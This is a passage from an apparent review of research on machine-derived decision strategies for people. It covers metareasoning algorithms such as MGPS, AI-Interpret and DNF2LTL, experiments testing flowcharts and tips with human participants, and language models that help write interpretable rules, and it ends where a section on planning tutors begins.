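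This method is fast enough to judge a learner's choices while they practise, and Heindrich and colleagues found it better than the existing methods they compared it with. But it may stop too soon, because one rough reading may be too weak to justify its fee even when three together would be well worth the money.

### Choosing between projects

Heindrich and Lieder adapted MGPO to a decision that an Iranian financial institution had faced. It had to choose one of five projects, which six experts had rated from one to five on six criteria. The institution had all the ratings from the start, but Heindrich and Lieder assumed that the decision-maker has to pay for each rating and can ask for at most five. The experts differ in reliability, and one criterion, organisational readiness, has a weight of 0.47, nearly half the total.

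Each of the 180 possible questions has either one of five answers or no answer yet, so there are 6¹⁸⁰ possible beliefs, a number with 141 digits. The MGPS method looks one question ahead. For each rating an expert might give, it calculates how likely that rating is, how it would change the estimate of the project, and whether a different project would then rank first. The value of the question is the average improvement in the choice, minus a charge for the expert's fee.

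In the resulting strategy, the decision-maker asks one of the two most reliable experts to rate the organisational readiness of any project. If the rating is below five, they ask the same expert about another project. If it is five, they ask the other reliable expert for a second opinion, and choose the project if that rating is also five. Otherwise they move on to another project, until they have used up their five questions. The strategy is easy to follow, but few people would guess that they should ignore four of the experts and five of the criteria.

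Heindrich and Lieder compared MGPS with PO-UCT, a general-purpose algorithm that simulates many possible sequences of questions and answers before choosing each question. They ran both on the same 5,000 randomly generated versions of the problem. A score of 0 is the average result of asking questions at random, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation better.

| Method | Score | Seconds per problem |
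|---|---|---|
| MGPS | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| PO-UCT, 10 steps | −0.43 | 0.02 |
| PO-UCT, 100 steps | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| PO-UCT, 1,000 steps | 0.87 | 2.36 |
| PO-UCT, 5,000 steps | 0.91 | 10.89 |

MGPS scored slightly higher than the slowest version of PO-UCT in a twelfth of the time. Heindrich and Lieder expect that PO-UCT would catch up if it had far more steps. Speed is the more important advantage, because a tutor has to give feedback while the learner waits. Both algorithms used the same model of the problem, so the benchmark doesn't test whether that model fits the institution's real decision.

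### The price of thinking

All these methods need someone to set a price for each step, and the best strategy can change with that price. If a click in the spider game cost 10 cents, looking at all twelve places would become a better strategy than checking end points until a +48 appeared, earning an average of $44.1 a round instead of $42.6. At $7 a click, a player who had found +24 should stop, because another look would improve the decision by only $6 on average. At more than $18 a click, it would be best not to look at all.

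In the game, the experimenters set the fee, so they know that the strategy fits it. In a real decision, such amounts have to be estimated. For the project choice, Heindrich and Lieder used rough estimates of $5,000 for an expert's advice and $10 million for what was at stake. Their model did not count the manager's own time and effort.

Counting steps also leaves out much of what makes a strategy hard for people. The formula penalizes an easy click as much as one that the player can choose only after a long comparison, and it doesn't penalize the effort of remembering the rule. Skirzyński and colleagues define the resource-rational strategy as the best one that a person's brain can carry out. The search methods don't have this restriction, so they can produce a strategy that uses few clicks but is too complicated to learn, as happens with constant variance. The strategies they find are good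 candidates, but researchers need to test them on people to find out which ones suit human limits.

### When the model of the task is wrong

Mistakes about the task may be even more damaging. As *Leveraging machine learning to automatically derive robust decision strategies* (2022) points out, the strategies are only as good as the model of the decision problem, and even experts cannot describe their field completely and accurately. In the project choice, for instance, Heindrich and Lieder estimated each expert's reliability from how far their ratings were from the average of the others. An expert who was right when everyone else was wrong would count as unreliable, and people following the strategy would not ask them.

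In *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies*, Kemtur, Jain and colleagues (2020) present a method that allows for errors in the description. They tested it on a three-step game with three places at each step. One place holds a gain or loss of 24 or 48 points, another holds 4 or 8, and the third holds 1 or 2. The first two steps share one of six possible arrangements, and the last step also has one of six, which may be different. This makes 36 equally likely environments.

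The program does not know which environment is the true one. It has only a description from an imaginary person who has played the game and makes one of two errors. Half the time, the person remembers the last step best and describes all three steps as if they were like it. The other half, the person doesn't notice that the last step is different and describes it as if it were like the first two. Either way, the description gives every step the same arrangement, but only 6 of the 36 environments are like that.

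The method uses Bayes' rule to work back from the description i to the environments e that could have produced it:

P(e | i) = P(e) · P(i | e)/P(i).

Eleven environments could produce any one description. In one of them, the description is correct and both errors produce it, so P(i | e) is 1. In each of the other ten, only one of the errors produces it, so P(i | e) is ½. The probability that the description is correct is therefore 1/(1 + 10 × ½), or one in six. The program then looks for the strategy with the best average result over all eleven environments, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

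An ordinary method that treats the description as correct learns to click the three places where the large amounts should be and then stop, whatever it finds. The robust strategy starts similarly, but if one of those places holds a small amount, it keeps checking other places at that step until it finds the large one.

In simulations, reasoning about possible errors raised the average score of BMPS from 42.5 to 53.3 points. That was 99% of the possible improvement over choosing a path blindly. Two methods based on neural networks also improved, one from 35.8 to 46.3 and the other from 35.5 to 49.2.

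Kemtur and colleagues recruited 300 people online to test whether the robust strategy would help them. Everyone played five practice rounds and 15 test rounds in the true environment. Between practice and testing, one group watched ten click-by-click demonstrations of the robust strategy, a second watched ten of a strategy designed as if the description were accurate, and a third had no training. Both trained groups could review the demonstrations, and their bonus depended partly on a quiz about the strategy. The researchers excluded the 3% of participants who admitted to not paying attention or not trying, and then the 15% of the rest who made no clicks in more than half of the test rounds.

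| Group | Points per test round | Share of the best possible score | Rounds in which people looked at all the most informative places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust strategy | 39.5 | 73.6% | 62.0% |
| Strategy that trusted the description | 32.9 | 61.5% | 41.3% |
| No training | 29.9 | 56.8% | 46.7% |

The group that learned the robust strategy did significantly better than both other groups. The three-point difference between those two was not statistically significant, so training people in a strategy for the wrong environment may not have helped them.

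The comparison with the untrained group slightly favors the tutor, because those people also had less exposure to the game before the test. The comparison between the two tutors is fairer in this respect, but they differed in their method as well as in whether they allowed for errors. The robust tutor used BMPS and the other used a neural network, which did worse in the simulations even when both methods treated the description as accurate. Of the 17.5 points that separated the two strategies in simulation, 10.8 came from allowing for errors and 6.7 from using BMPS. Both probably contributed to the difference between the groups.

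The robust method also had an advantage it would not have with a real expert, because Kemtur and colleagues gave it the exact model of memory errors that had produced the descriptions, including how often each error occurred. Real people make errors that nobody has thought to include, and if the true environment is not among those the program considers, averaging over the others may not help. Even with a complete list, the strategy with the best average result can do very badly in an unlikely environment. This hardly matters in a game where losses are small and players get another round. For a decision about someone's savings, the model would also have to weight a ruinous loss heavily enough for the program to avoid it.

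## Turning a learned policy into rules a person can follow

Nobody could learn the optimal policy for the spider game as it stands, so someone has to reduce it to a few questions or instructions. Skirzyński and colleagues built an algorithm, AI-Interpret, that does this. It takes recordings of what a policy does and searches for a short rule that performs nearly as well. Because it needs only these recordings, it can describe any policy that someone can run and record, however it was found.

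*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 88 works that try to make machine policies readable. In 54 of them, the policy is readable from the start. The other 34 create a simpler substitute for an existing policy, as AI-Interpret does with its rules.

### Describing each click

For each version of the game, Skirzyński and colleagues recorded 64 rounds played by the optimal policy. Each recorded step consists of the information available and the click the policy made. AI-Interpret describes these steps with predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a click in a given situation. Examples are "this place is still hidden" and "the last amount uncovered was the highest possible".

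The researchers wrote 41 basic predicates. Some describe a single place, some compare it with other places (for instance, whether it is the farthest from the start), and some describe the whole situation. A small grammar combined them into 14,206 predicates, so each recorded click became a row of 14,206 true-or-false values. AI-Interpret then sorted clicks with similar rows into clusters, using 18 for the games with increasing and constant variance and 23 for the game with decreasing variance.

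### Fitting a formula

To find a rule, AI-Interpret uses an older method, Logical Program Policies. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, developed it to learn games from a handful of demonstrations. A rule in this method is a formula that is true if click a is allowed in state s, such as

h(s, a) = (f₁ ∧ f₂) ∨ (f₃ ∧ ¬f₄),

where each f is a predicate, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". If the formula allows several clicks, the player picks one of them at random. In the spider game, a player stops looking when it allows none.

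The method needs examples of bad clicks as well as good ones. Silver and colleagues treated every action that the expert did not take as bad. This would mislead in the spider game with increasing variance, where all six end points are equally good first clicks but a recording contains only one of them. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore counted a click as bad only if the optimal policy rates it lower than the best one. A standard program then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates the good clicks from the bad. Each route through the tree to a "yes" becomes a chain of predicates joined by "and", and the formula joins these chains with "or".

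A formula's score is its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood. The prior is lower for formulas with more predicates or more complicated ones. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities the formula gives to the recorded clicks. At the start of a round, a rule that allows only end points gives a recorded click on an end point a probability of 1/6, while a rule that allows any place gives it 1/12. The best-scoring formula is therefore short and allows few clicks that the policy wouldn't make.

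Silver and colleagues tested the method on six strategy games played on grids. From five or fewer demonstrations, it learned rules that worked perfectly in new instances of all six games, while neural networks trained on the same demonstrations failed to generalise.

Machine policies for the spider game are harder to describe. If a formula rules out even one recorded click, that click has a probability of zero, so the product of all the click probabilities is also zero. A single unusual step that the predicates cannot express may therefore leave the method with no acceptable formula.

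### Leaving out the awkward steps

AI-Interpret gets around this by giving up on some of the recorded clicks. It ignores clusters with less than 2.5% of the clicks and then works as follows:

1. Fit a formula to each cluster separately. Multiply the probability of that formula by the cluster's share of all recorded clicks. A low result means that the cluster is small or hard to describe.
2. Fit formulas to all the clusters together, first with chains of one predicate, then with chains of up to two, and so on up to five.
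3. Play 100,000 simulated rounds with each formula. Keep the best one and any others that come within 2.5% of the original policy's reward of it, and choose the one with the fewest predicates.
4. Accept this formula if it earns at least 70% of the original policy's reward. Otherwise, remove the cluster with the lowest result in step 1 and go back to step 2.

A rule that passes the 70% threshold may do much better than 70%. But the algorithm stops at the first rule that passes, so a low threshold can make it return a mediocre rule when a better one is available.

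### The flowchart and its price

For the game with increasing variance, the resulting rule consists of two questions, which Skirzyński and colleagues worded as "Was the previously observed value a 48?" and "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?" The player thinks of a place to click and answers the questions about it, which leads to either "Click it" or "Don't click it". Once every place leads to "Don't click it", the player moves. In most rounds, this means clicking end points until a +48 appears.

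The flowchart's second question leads to unprofitable clicks in the 18% of rounds where none of the six end points holds +48. Once the player has seen all the end points, the highest places still hidden are the middle ones, followed by those next to the start. Someone who follows the flowchart exactly will click all six of these places, which costs $6 and raises the value of the chosen path by only about $3 on average. The optimal policy clicks them only to break a tie, a condition the flowchart leaves out.

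This costs little because it happens rarely. The flowchart earns $39.17 a round, compared with $39.7 for a player who stops after the six end points and $39.97 for the optimal policy. The loss is larger in the other two games:

| Game | Flowchart | Optimal policy | Share of optimal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing variance | $39.17 | $39.97 | 98% |
| Decreasing variance | $28.47 | $30.14 | 94% |
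| Constant variance | $7.03 | $9.33 | 75% |

With decreasing variance, the flowchart has people look at all three places next to the start and then move. Stopping at the first +48 would save them 69 cents a round on average. That is only 2.3% of the optimal reward, so the algorithm would select the flowchart's shorter rule even if it had considered the one that stops early.

When the variance is constant, people should look at places one or two steps from the start, always on the path that currently seems best, until they find a +10. Then they should look at both end points beyond it. If the best path now goes through the +10, they should stop. Otherwise, they should go back to looking at early places. Although this is the longest of the three rules, it loses a quarter of the reward.

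Keeping the rule short explains only part of that loss. When Skirzyński and colleagues gave AI-Interpret eight recorded rounds of this game instead of 64, its rules earned 91% of the optimal reward on average, under the same limit of five predicates. The rules from eight rounds varied a lot from run to run, so using fewer recordings doesn't reliably improve the rules. But the vocabulary could clearly express better rules than the one on the flowchart. Running the algorithm several times with a higher threshold and comparing the results would be worthwhile.

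Another option is to look for simple strategies from the start instead of simplifying a complicated one afterwards. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a search through short programs that penalises strategies with longer descriptions. The search has so far covered only bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. In planning tasks, the length penalty would account for the effort of remembering a rule, which a fee per click leaves out.

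### How much the clustering helps

Skirzyński and colleagues compared AI-Interpret with two simpler methods, Logical Program Policies alone and Binary-Interpret. Like AI-Interpret, Binary-Interpret leaves out some of the recordings when it fails, but it picks them at random. The researchers used four versions of the spider game, with 8, 64 or 128 recorded rounds of each, and ran each method ten times on each of the 12 resulting problems.

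| Method | Average share of optimal reward | Runs that found a rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Interpret | 87.3% | 120 of 120 |
| Binary-Interpret | 31.1% | 40 of 120 |
| Logical Program Policies alone | 19.5% | 26 of 120 |

The paper's summary table lists success rates of 37.5% and 26.7% for the two simpler methods, but the counts for the individual problems work out to 33% and 22%. AI-Interpret has a much higher success rate by either set of figures.

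The averages understate how good the simpler methods' rules were, because a run that found no rule counts as zero. When the methods did find a rule, Binary-Interpret's earned about 93% of the optimal reward and those from Logical Program Policies alone earned about 90%, though most of these successes were in the easiest game, the one with increasing variance. So the clustering mainly helps by making it more likely that the method finds a rule.

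Logical Program Policies, used alone, found rules less often when given more data. With constant variance, it found a rule in six of ten runs from eight recorded rounds, but in none from 64 or 128. This may be because longer recordings contain more odd steps, any of which can rule out an otherwise good formula. AI-Interpret instead based its rules on a subset of the recorded steps, 59% on average and 84% with increasing variance.

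The comparison is good evidence that dropping clusters works better than dropping recordings at random. But all 12 problems were versions of one game, and the same researchers had written the predicates for that game, so the results are weak evidence that AI-Interpret would do as well on a different kind of decision.

### Step-by-step instructions

A flowchart of this kind is tedious to use because people have to think of a click before they can check it against the flowchart. Becker and colleagues wanted instructions that tell people what to do next, and found that people follow these more accurately than flowcharts. Their algorithm, DNF2LTL, turns AI-Interpret's formulas into ordered steps. It converts disjunctive normal form (DNF), the "or" of "and" chains described above, into linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words for time such as "next", "until" and "unless".

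DNF2LTL splits the formula into its chains and uses the recorded rounds to find the order in which they applied. For each switch from one chain to the next, it looks for a condition that was false before the switch and true after it, and makes this the "until" of the earlier step. If some rounds ended early, it adds an "unless", and if the steps repeat, it adds an instruction to go back. It then removes predicates one at a time when doing so makes the recorded clicks more likely.

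For the game with increasing variance, the result is a single step:

(click a hidden place as far from the start as possible) UNTIL (all end points are visible OR the last amount was +48).

The new "until" also fixes the flaw in the flowchart, because the player now stops after the sixth end point. Someone who follows it would earn the full $39.7 a round on average.

A dictionary then supplies words for a particular task. Becker and colleagues used the formula for a road trip, in which people pay to look up hotel prices on the way to a city with an airport. Their instructions are to look up the most distant hotels first, and to continue until they have checked them all or found the lowest possible price. For people choosing a mortgage, other dictionary entries turn the same formula into an instruction to look at the interest rates for the most distant years first.

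This is an efficient way to reuse a strategy, but the algorithm doesn't check that it suits the new task. A person has to judge whether distant hotels and late interest rates matter most, as the end points do in the game. The advice would be wrong for a mortgage that the borrower will pay off in three years.

### Describing strategies people already use

The same tools can describe the strategies that untrained people use. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* presents Human-Interpret, a method that groups people's click sequences by similarity, fits a formula to each group with AI-Interpret and turns the formula into instructions with DNF2LTL. The method compares the reward each formula earns with the reward earned by the strategy it describes. It doesn't require the formula to earn a large share of the optimal reward, because a good description of a bad strategy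 should also earn little.

The researchers applied Human-Interpret to the clicks of 180 people in the game with increasing variance. Jain and colleagues had already identified 79 strategies by going through the same data by hand, which took about 120 days. Human-Interpret found five in 20 days, including about two weeks for analysing the problem and preparing the predicates. Four of the five matched strategies on the earlier list and accounted for 51% of people's planning steps. The fifth was an oversimplified version of a real strategy.

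Human-Interpret may also have corrected the earlier manual analysis on one point. It attributed 31% of people's behaviour to a strategy of checking both end points on one branch before moving to another. The manual analysis had put this at 0.36%, probably because it counted most of these rounds under the more general strategy of checking end points in any order.

But Human-Interpret missed one of the three most common strategies. In about 6% of rounds, people checked end points until they had found the second-highest amount twice in a row. The researchers had not written a predicate for the second-highest amount, so no formula could express this strategy.

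### What people still did by hand

AI-Interpret can only build strategies by choosing and combining predicates that people have given it. One of the predicates for the spider game, "the last amount uncovered was the highest possible", is already half of the best strategy for increasing variance. The researchers had studied the game for years and had a good idea of what would matter. In a field where a machine's strategy depends on something nobody has thought of, they would not know which predicates to write. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a task like chess might need new ones.

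People also did much of the translation from formulas into English. Skirzyński and colleagues translated the flowcharts themselves and adjusted the wording after testing it on people. DNF2LTL fills in its sentences automatically, but people wrote the dictionary for each task and chose the phrases that participants in pilot studies followed best. They also listed the conditions that could follow "until".

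Language models can now do parts of this work. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a model writes both the predicates and the rule for simple computer games. For a game about unlocking a door, the predicates were short programs that check, for example, whether a key is directly ahead. The model then combined them into a rule: open the door if it is directly ahead, pick up a key if one is visible, go to the door once you have the key, and otherwise explore. People still watched each rule in action and told the model what had gone wrong. The rules were used to train other programs, so nobody had to learn them.

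A language model can also propose whole rules. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it suggests rules for deciding who should get a scarce resource first, and a second program learns by trial and error which rule to apply. In *Translate Policy to Language* (2025), Yang, Zeng and colleagues trained a language model to explain a policy's decisions. People and other language models predicted those decisions more accurately with its explanations than with those from models trained in other ways, and found its explanations easier to take in and act on.

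Research on human reasoning has gone further in automating the search. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied people's wrong answers to puzzles in which they infer a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. They gave a language model a program for the correct rule and one person's wrong answer, and asked it for small changes to the program. A computer ran each changed program and kept it only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. This method accounted for 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts. For half of the puzzles, LeGris and colleagues also tried every possible change to a single line, over 16 million changes in all. On those puzzles, the exhaustive search explained about half as many attempts as the language model did.

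The language model also wrote most of the missing correct programs for the other half of the puzzles. All the programs used a language that someone had designed by hand for these puzzles, so the model did not invent the vocabulary.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that searches guided by language models inherit biases from the models' training data. A model asked for useful predicates to use in the rules will probably suggest ones that people usually write about, and could miss what is new about a machine's strategy. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) use a separate program to reject proposed models of human behaviour that have an invalid structure. Such a filter cannot add useful predicates that the model failed to suggest.

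For a game this small, current language models could very likely write usable predicates and clear instructions. AI-Interpret's simulated rounds would still be a good safeguard, because they measure how much a rule earns regardless of who or what wrote its predicates. But they test the formula, not the English instructions that people read, so only a trial with people will reveal whether a phrase like "the most distant hotels" means something different to travellers than it does in the program.

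## Whether people decide better with the rules in front of them

A flowchart that earns $39 a round in simulation may earn much less when people use it, because they can misread it, lose patience or prefer their own ideas. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore tested their three flowcharts on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each experiment, two randomly assigned groups played ten test rounds of the planning game with the monkey and the tree, and one group had a flowchart to help.

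The researchers measured decisions by the expected score, which is the total a player has uncovered on the best-looking path just before moving, minus the fees for clicking. Hidden places count as zero, their average value, so luck with them doesn't affect the score.

They measured use of the strategy by click agreement,

click agreement = matching clicks / (matching clicks + other clicks),

where a matching click is one that the flowchart allows. If a player moves too soon, the missing clicks count as "other". The number missing is the flowchart's average number of clicks minus the player's own, which makes the measure rough. With increasing variance, the flowchart makes fewer than five clicks a round on average, so a player who gives up after five unlucky clicks gets no penalty, even though the flowchart says to continue.

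These are the medians for each group, without and with the flowchart:

| Game | People analysed | Click agreement | Expected score | Share of optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing variance | 157 | 46.6% → 74.1% | $33.25 → $36.80 | 83.2% → 92.1% |
| Decreasing variance | 146 | 44.7% → 65.7% | $22.85 → $24.45 | 75.8% → 81.1% |
| Constant variance | 119 | 33.5% → 54.0% | $4.00 → $6.20 | 42.9% → 66.5% |

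All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in score with decreasing variance. Even with a flowchart, most people didn't follow the strategy closely. Among flowchart users, 48% had a click agreement above 80% with increasing variance, 37% with decreasing variance and 25% with constant variance. Without a flowchart, the figures were 9%, 9% and 0%.

The flowchart for constant variance needed much more preparation than the other two. Its experiment took 51 minutes on average, compared with about ten for each of the others. Both groups practised answering questions like those in the flowchart, and the flowchart group then answered the real questions one at a time on screen. The researchers excluded the 20% of people who needed four or more attempts to pass a quiz, so the result applies to people who understood the instructions fairly well.

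The two groups in each experiment also had different goals. The researchers told the controls to maximise their score and paid them a bonus for it, but told the flowchart users to follow the flowchart and paid them for doing so. With constant variance, flowchart users gained or lost 10 cents with every click, while a typical control earned about 8 cents for a whole round. The rise in click agreement therefore shows mainly that people can follow the flowcharts when they are paid to. The rise in score is better evidence that the flowcharts contain good advice, since flowchart users earned nothing extra for a high score. But it doesn't show that people would choose to follow the advice, and part of the rise may come from their stronger incentive to concentrate.

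### Where the flowcharts helped most

Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that their approach is most promising where people's intuitions work badly and the best strategy is fairly simple. This makes sense, because people gain little from a rule that they already follow or that is too complicated for them to carry out. With decreasing variance, for example, the large amounts are next to the start, where many people look first anyway.

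The medians only partly support this explanation. With decreasing variance, the median control score was about $7 below optimal, about the same as with increasing variance, so controls had plenty of room to improve. The average scores fit the explanation better. With increasing variance, some controls did very badly, and the flowchart raised the average score by $6.06, from $28.41 to $34.47. It raised the average by only $1.27 with decreasing variance and $1.78 with constant variance.

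As a share of the optimal score, however, people gained the most with constant variance, which had the most complicated flowchart. Their own strategies left so much room for improvement there that the flowchart helped a lot even though they followed it imperfectly. That flowchart also took the most training, so a simpler rule may be better when people don't have an hour to prepare.

### Flowcharts compared with feedback

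In their fourth experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues compared the flowcharts with performance feedback. They recruited 481 people, excluded the 41 who never clicked in the test, and divided the rest between the three versions of the game. About half had a flowchart. The others planned without one, and after their first move they got feedback on whether they had gone towards the best path. If they hadn't, they were shown the right direction and had to wait, for example 26 seconds for a mistake that lost them 26 points.

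The median score was 20.10 points with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback, and median click agreement was 49.8% with flowcharts and 34.9% with feedback. These medians combine games with very different stakes, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Flowchart users did significantly better with increasing and constant variance, but neither score nor click agreement differed significantly with decreasing variance. All the groups had only a short introduction this time, and the flowchart helped most with increasing variance, as the researchers' explanation predicts.

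The feedback was a weak comparison for the flowchart. It was based on people's moves, not their clicks, so it didn't show them what they should have looked at. Players could even be penalized for planning well. A player who stops at the first +48, as the best strategy requires, may have to wait because a path they were right not to check happened to be slightly better. Flowchart users could also see the advice throughout each round, while the others had to work out a strategy from ten rounds of feedback. Both groups improved, and the feedback group never caught up, but ten rounds is a short time to discover a strategy.

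### Step-by-step instructions

Becker and colleagues compared flowcharts with step-by-step instructions for the constant-variance strategy. They disguised the planning game by telling 42 people that they had to enter a passcode to land on an alien planet. Coloured marks on each place showed the properties that mattered, such as lying on the most promising path. Half the participants had a flowchart about the colours. The other half had two sentences telling them to click the places with green and orange marks until they found a +10, and then those with blue and pink marks. Everyone started with a $2 bonus and lost 20 cents for each round with a mistake.

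People given the two sentences had an average click agreement of 85.2%, compared with 68.8% for those given the flowchart. They also took 21.0 seconds rather than 31.6. Their clicks would have earned an average of 6.6 points a round in the real game, compared with 5.5, though this difference was not statistically significant.

Because both groups had the same task and pay, this is a fairer comparison than those between flowchart users and controls. But the sample was small, and the researchers had written the two sentences themselves, so the result supports the format rather than the algorithm that later produced such instructions. The sentences also leave out one part of the flowchart's strategy, going back to the early places if the path through the +10 turns out not to be the best, and this omission may explain some of their advantage. The computer had already done the hardest part for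 both groups by colouring the most promising path.

### Planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage

Becker and colleagues then tested automatically generated instructions on two more realistic tasks. They recruited 111 people through Prolific, another site for online studies, and analysed results from 109. Everyone did eight rounds of each task, and 55 of them had instructions at the top of the screen, headed "Advice for scoring a high bonus". They could ignore the advice, and both groups earned bonuses for good decisions, which avoids the main problem with the earlier payments.

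In the road-trip task, people had $500 to travel to any city with an airport, staying in a hotel in each city on the way. They could look up a city's cheapest hotel for $10. Hotels along the way cost $30 to $45, and most airport hotels cost $260 to $380, but one airport city, chosen at random, had a hotel for $20. The researchers told everyone about the $20 hotel. Finding it saved at least $240, so it made sense to follow the instructions, which said to search the airport cities first and stop once it turned up.

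In the mortgage task, people chose between three loans with different interest rates for the first year, the next five years and the last 25 years. One loan's rates tended to rise from about 0.5% to 2.5%, another's stayed at about 1.5%, and the third's fell from about 2.5% to 0.5%. All the rates were hidden, and people could uncover up to three for free. The loan with falling rates was always the cheapest overall, so the instructions were to look at the rates for the last 25 years.

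| Average result | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Road trip: early searches that were for airport cities | 35.1% | 63.8% |
| Road trip: click agreement | 27.9% | 49.8% |
| Road trip: money left, after search fees | $237.4 | $276.3 |
| Mortgage: early clicks on the long-term rates | 50.8% | 83.3% |
| Mortgage: click agreement | 50.4% | 82.9% |
| Mortgage: choice of the cheapest loan | 46.8% | 80.7% |

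The measure of early searches included only the first few searches, as many as there were final options. For example, if a trip had two possible airport cities, the measure was the share of the first two searches that were for those cities.

All the improvements were statistically significant, and the improvement in the mortgage task was large. Choosing at random would find the cheapest loan a third of the time, so the controls did only a little better than chance. The advice helped less in the road trip task, where people had to type the names of cities and pay for each search. When people departed from the recommended strategy in either task, they most often began with the nearest outcome (35% of those rounds). In another 31%, they started at the far end but then did something else, usually on the second click, and in 21% they looked at nothing.

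The mortgage task is very different from choosing a real mortgage. Lenders don't normally hide their rates behind boxes, and a borrower who sees the whole table can add up the costs. The task also exaggerates the importance of late rates, because borrowers usually pay off part of the loan over time and so owe less in later years. The result still shows that people will use good advice about where to look when they can't look everywhere.

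Becker and colleagues also consider why people followed the advice. People may have understood that the distant outcomes matter most because they vary most, or they may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations. In the road trip, 74.7% of people's early searches were for airport cities if they had found the $20 hotel in the previous round, compared with 23.2% if they hadn't. This is weak evidence that success taught people to look there, because people who already searched the airport cities first were also more likely to find the hotel.

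### Tips for a virtual kitchen

A single tip leaves people to work out the rest of the strategy for themselves. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Park Sinchaisri, latest version 2025) tested such tips in a game about running a kitchen. The player assigns jobs to virtual workers and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Making each burger means chopping the meat, cooking it and plating it, in that order. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps, the sous-chef in 8 and the server in 12, but the server is the fastest at plating. The player often has to choose between giving a worker a job they are slow at and leaving them idle.

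To find a tip, the researchers first recorded people playing without help and used reinforcement learning to train a program to play well. They then gave each possible tip a score,

score = (1/k) Σ Q(s, a′),

where k is the number of recorded games and the sum is over every decision in them. In situation s, a′ is the action recommended by the tip if the tip applies, and otherwise the action the person took. Q is the value of taking that action and playing well from then on. The winning tip is therefore the one that would correct people's most expensive mistakes. The calculation assumes that following the tip won't greatly change which situations people get into later.

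The researchers compared this tip with one that earlier players had voted the most helpful and with one from a simpler algorithm. That algorithm favoured actions that the optimal strategy takes often, whether or not they matter much. A fourth group got no tip. All four groups earned bonuses for finishing quickly.

In the harder version of the game, people played two rounds with all three workers and then four rounds without the chef. According to Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, in *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, these were the results in the last round, where the best possible time was 34 steps:

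| Source of the tip | Tip | Average steps | Players with the best possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | None | 37.82 | Under 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Server should cook twice | 37.14 | 19% |
| Earlier players | Server should cook once | 37.62 | Under 1% |
| Simpler algorithm | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 | Under 1% |

The tip from reinforcement learning saved only 0.68 steps on average, but it let almost a fifth of players find a perfect solution that hardly anyone else found. The tip contradicts what people have just learned, which is that the server is the slowest cook and should never cook while the chef is there. But when the server cooks two burgers, the sous-chef has time for other jobs. Earlier players realized that the server should cook more, but not how much more.

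The tip from the simpler algorithm was also part of the optimal strategy, yet people who received it did worse than people with no tip. It concerned a job near the end of the game and did not address the cooking, which caused most of the delay. Good advice can therefore do harm if people don't know how to fit it into the rest of their plan. Participants in pilot studies could not use several tips combined, so giving people more of the plan is not an easy solution.

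When all three workers were present throughout, the game was easier, and the tip was "Chef should never plate". The tip reduced the average time in the last round from 23.86 steps to 22.99 and raised the share of perfect games from 24% to 35%.

These were large experiments, with 1,317 of the 2,025 people who started the easier version included, and 1,011 of the 1,965 who started the harder one. The researchers had announced their exclusion criteria in advance, and one was failing to finish within 45 steps. A tip can affect whether someone finishes in time, so excluding people who didn't could have distorted the comparison between groups.

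### Following a tip and understanding it

Many players ignored the server tip at first. One wrote afterwards that it had seemed counterintuitive, but that they tried it after running into trouble and "came out ahead". The share of players who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Players who got the tip also became more likely to do other things the optimal strategy requires, such as having the server chop only once. The researchers take this as evidence that people learned more than the tip contained. That may be right, but some of the change could follow directly from the tip, because a server who is busy cooking two burgers has little time to chop.

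A further experiment with 1,496 people tested whether getting more people to follow the tip would improve their results. For the first two rounds without the chef, one group received the maximum bonus if the server cooked twice, however long the round took. In the last round, after this payment had ended, they still followed the tip 18% more than people who had only seen it, but finished just 0.4 steps sooner. Another group, who had the same payment and were also told that most of the best players followed the tip, followed it 13% more and finished 0.01 steps sooner. This makes click agreement look less reliable as a sign of understanding, especially in experiments that pay people for agreement.

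The tip stayed on the screen after the payment ended, and the flowcharts and the instructions for the road trip and the mortgage also remained available throughout the test rounds. These experiments therefore measured how well people decide with help. Someone who would have forgotten the strategy without that help could have done just as well as someone who had learned it.

An earlier conference paper by Becker and colleagues, *Encouraging far-sightedness with automatically generated descriptions of optimal planning strategies* (2021), came closer to testing what people learn by examining whether the benefits of a machine-made description carried over to other tasks. They carried over to a similar task in a different setting, but the effect on more realistic financial decisions was not statistically significant. In the later mortgage experiment, the advice told people which interest rates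 to look at, so they did not have to work out for themselves how a strategy from another task applied.

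## Tutors that give feedback on how people plan

People can follow a flowchart without learning its strategy. Tests of intelligent tutors are harder than tests of flowcharts. People practise with the tutor, usually for about ten rounds, and then play alone, with no advice on the screen and no bonus for doing what the program would have done.

The tutor that Callaway and colleagues built for the spider game gives metacognitive feedback, which addresses how a person reaches a decision rather than which option they choose. Instead of telling a player that they should have gone left, as ordinary feedback would, the tutor tells them that they should have looked at an end point before moving.

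### From a click to a waiting time

The tutor responds to every click, and also to the player's decision to stop clicking and move. It works in four steps:

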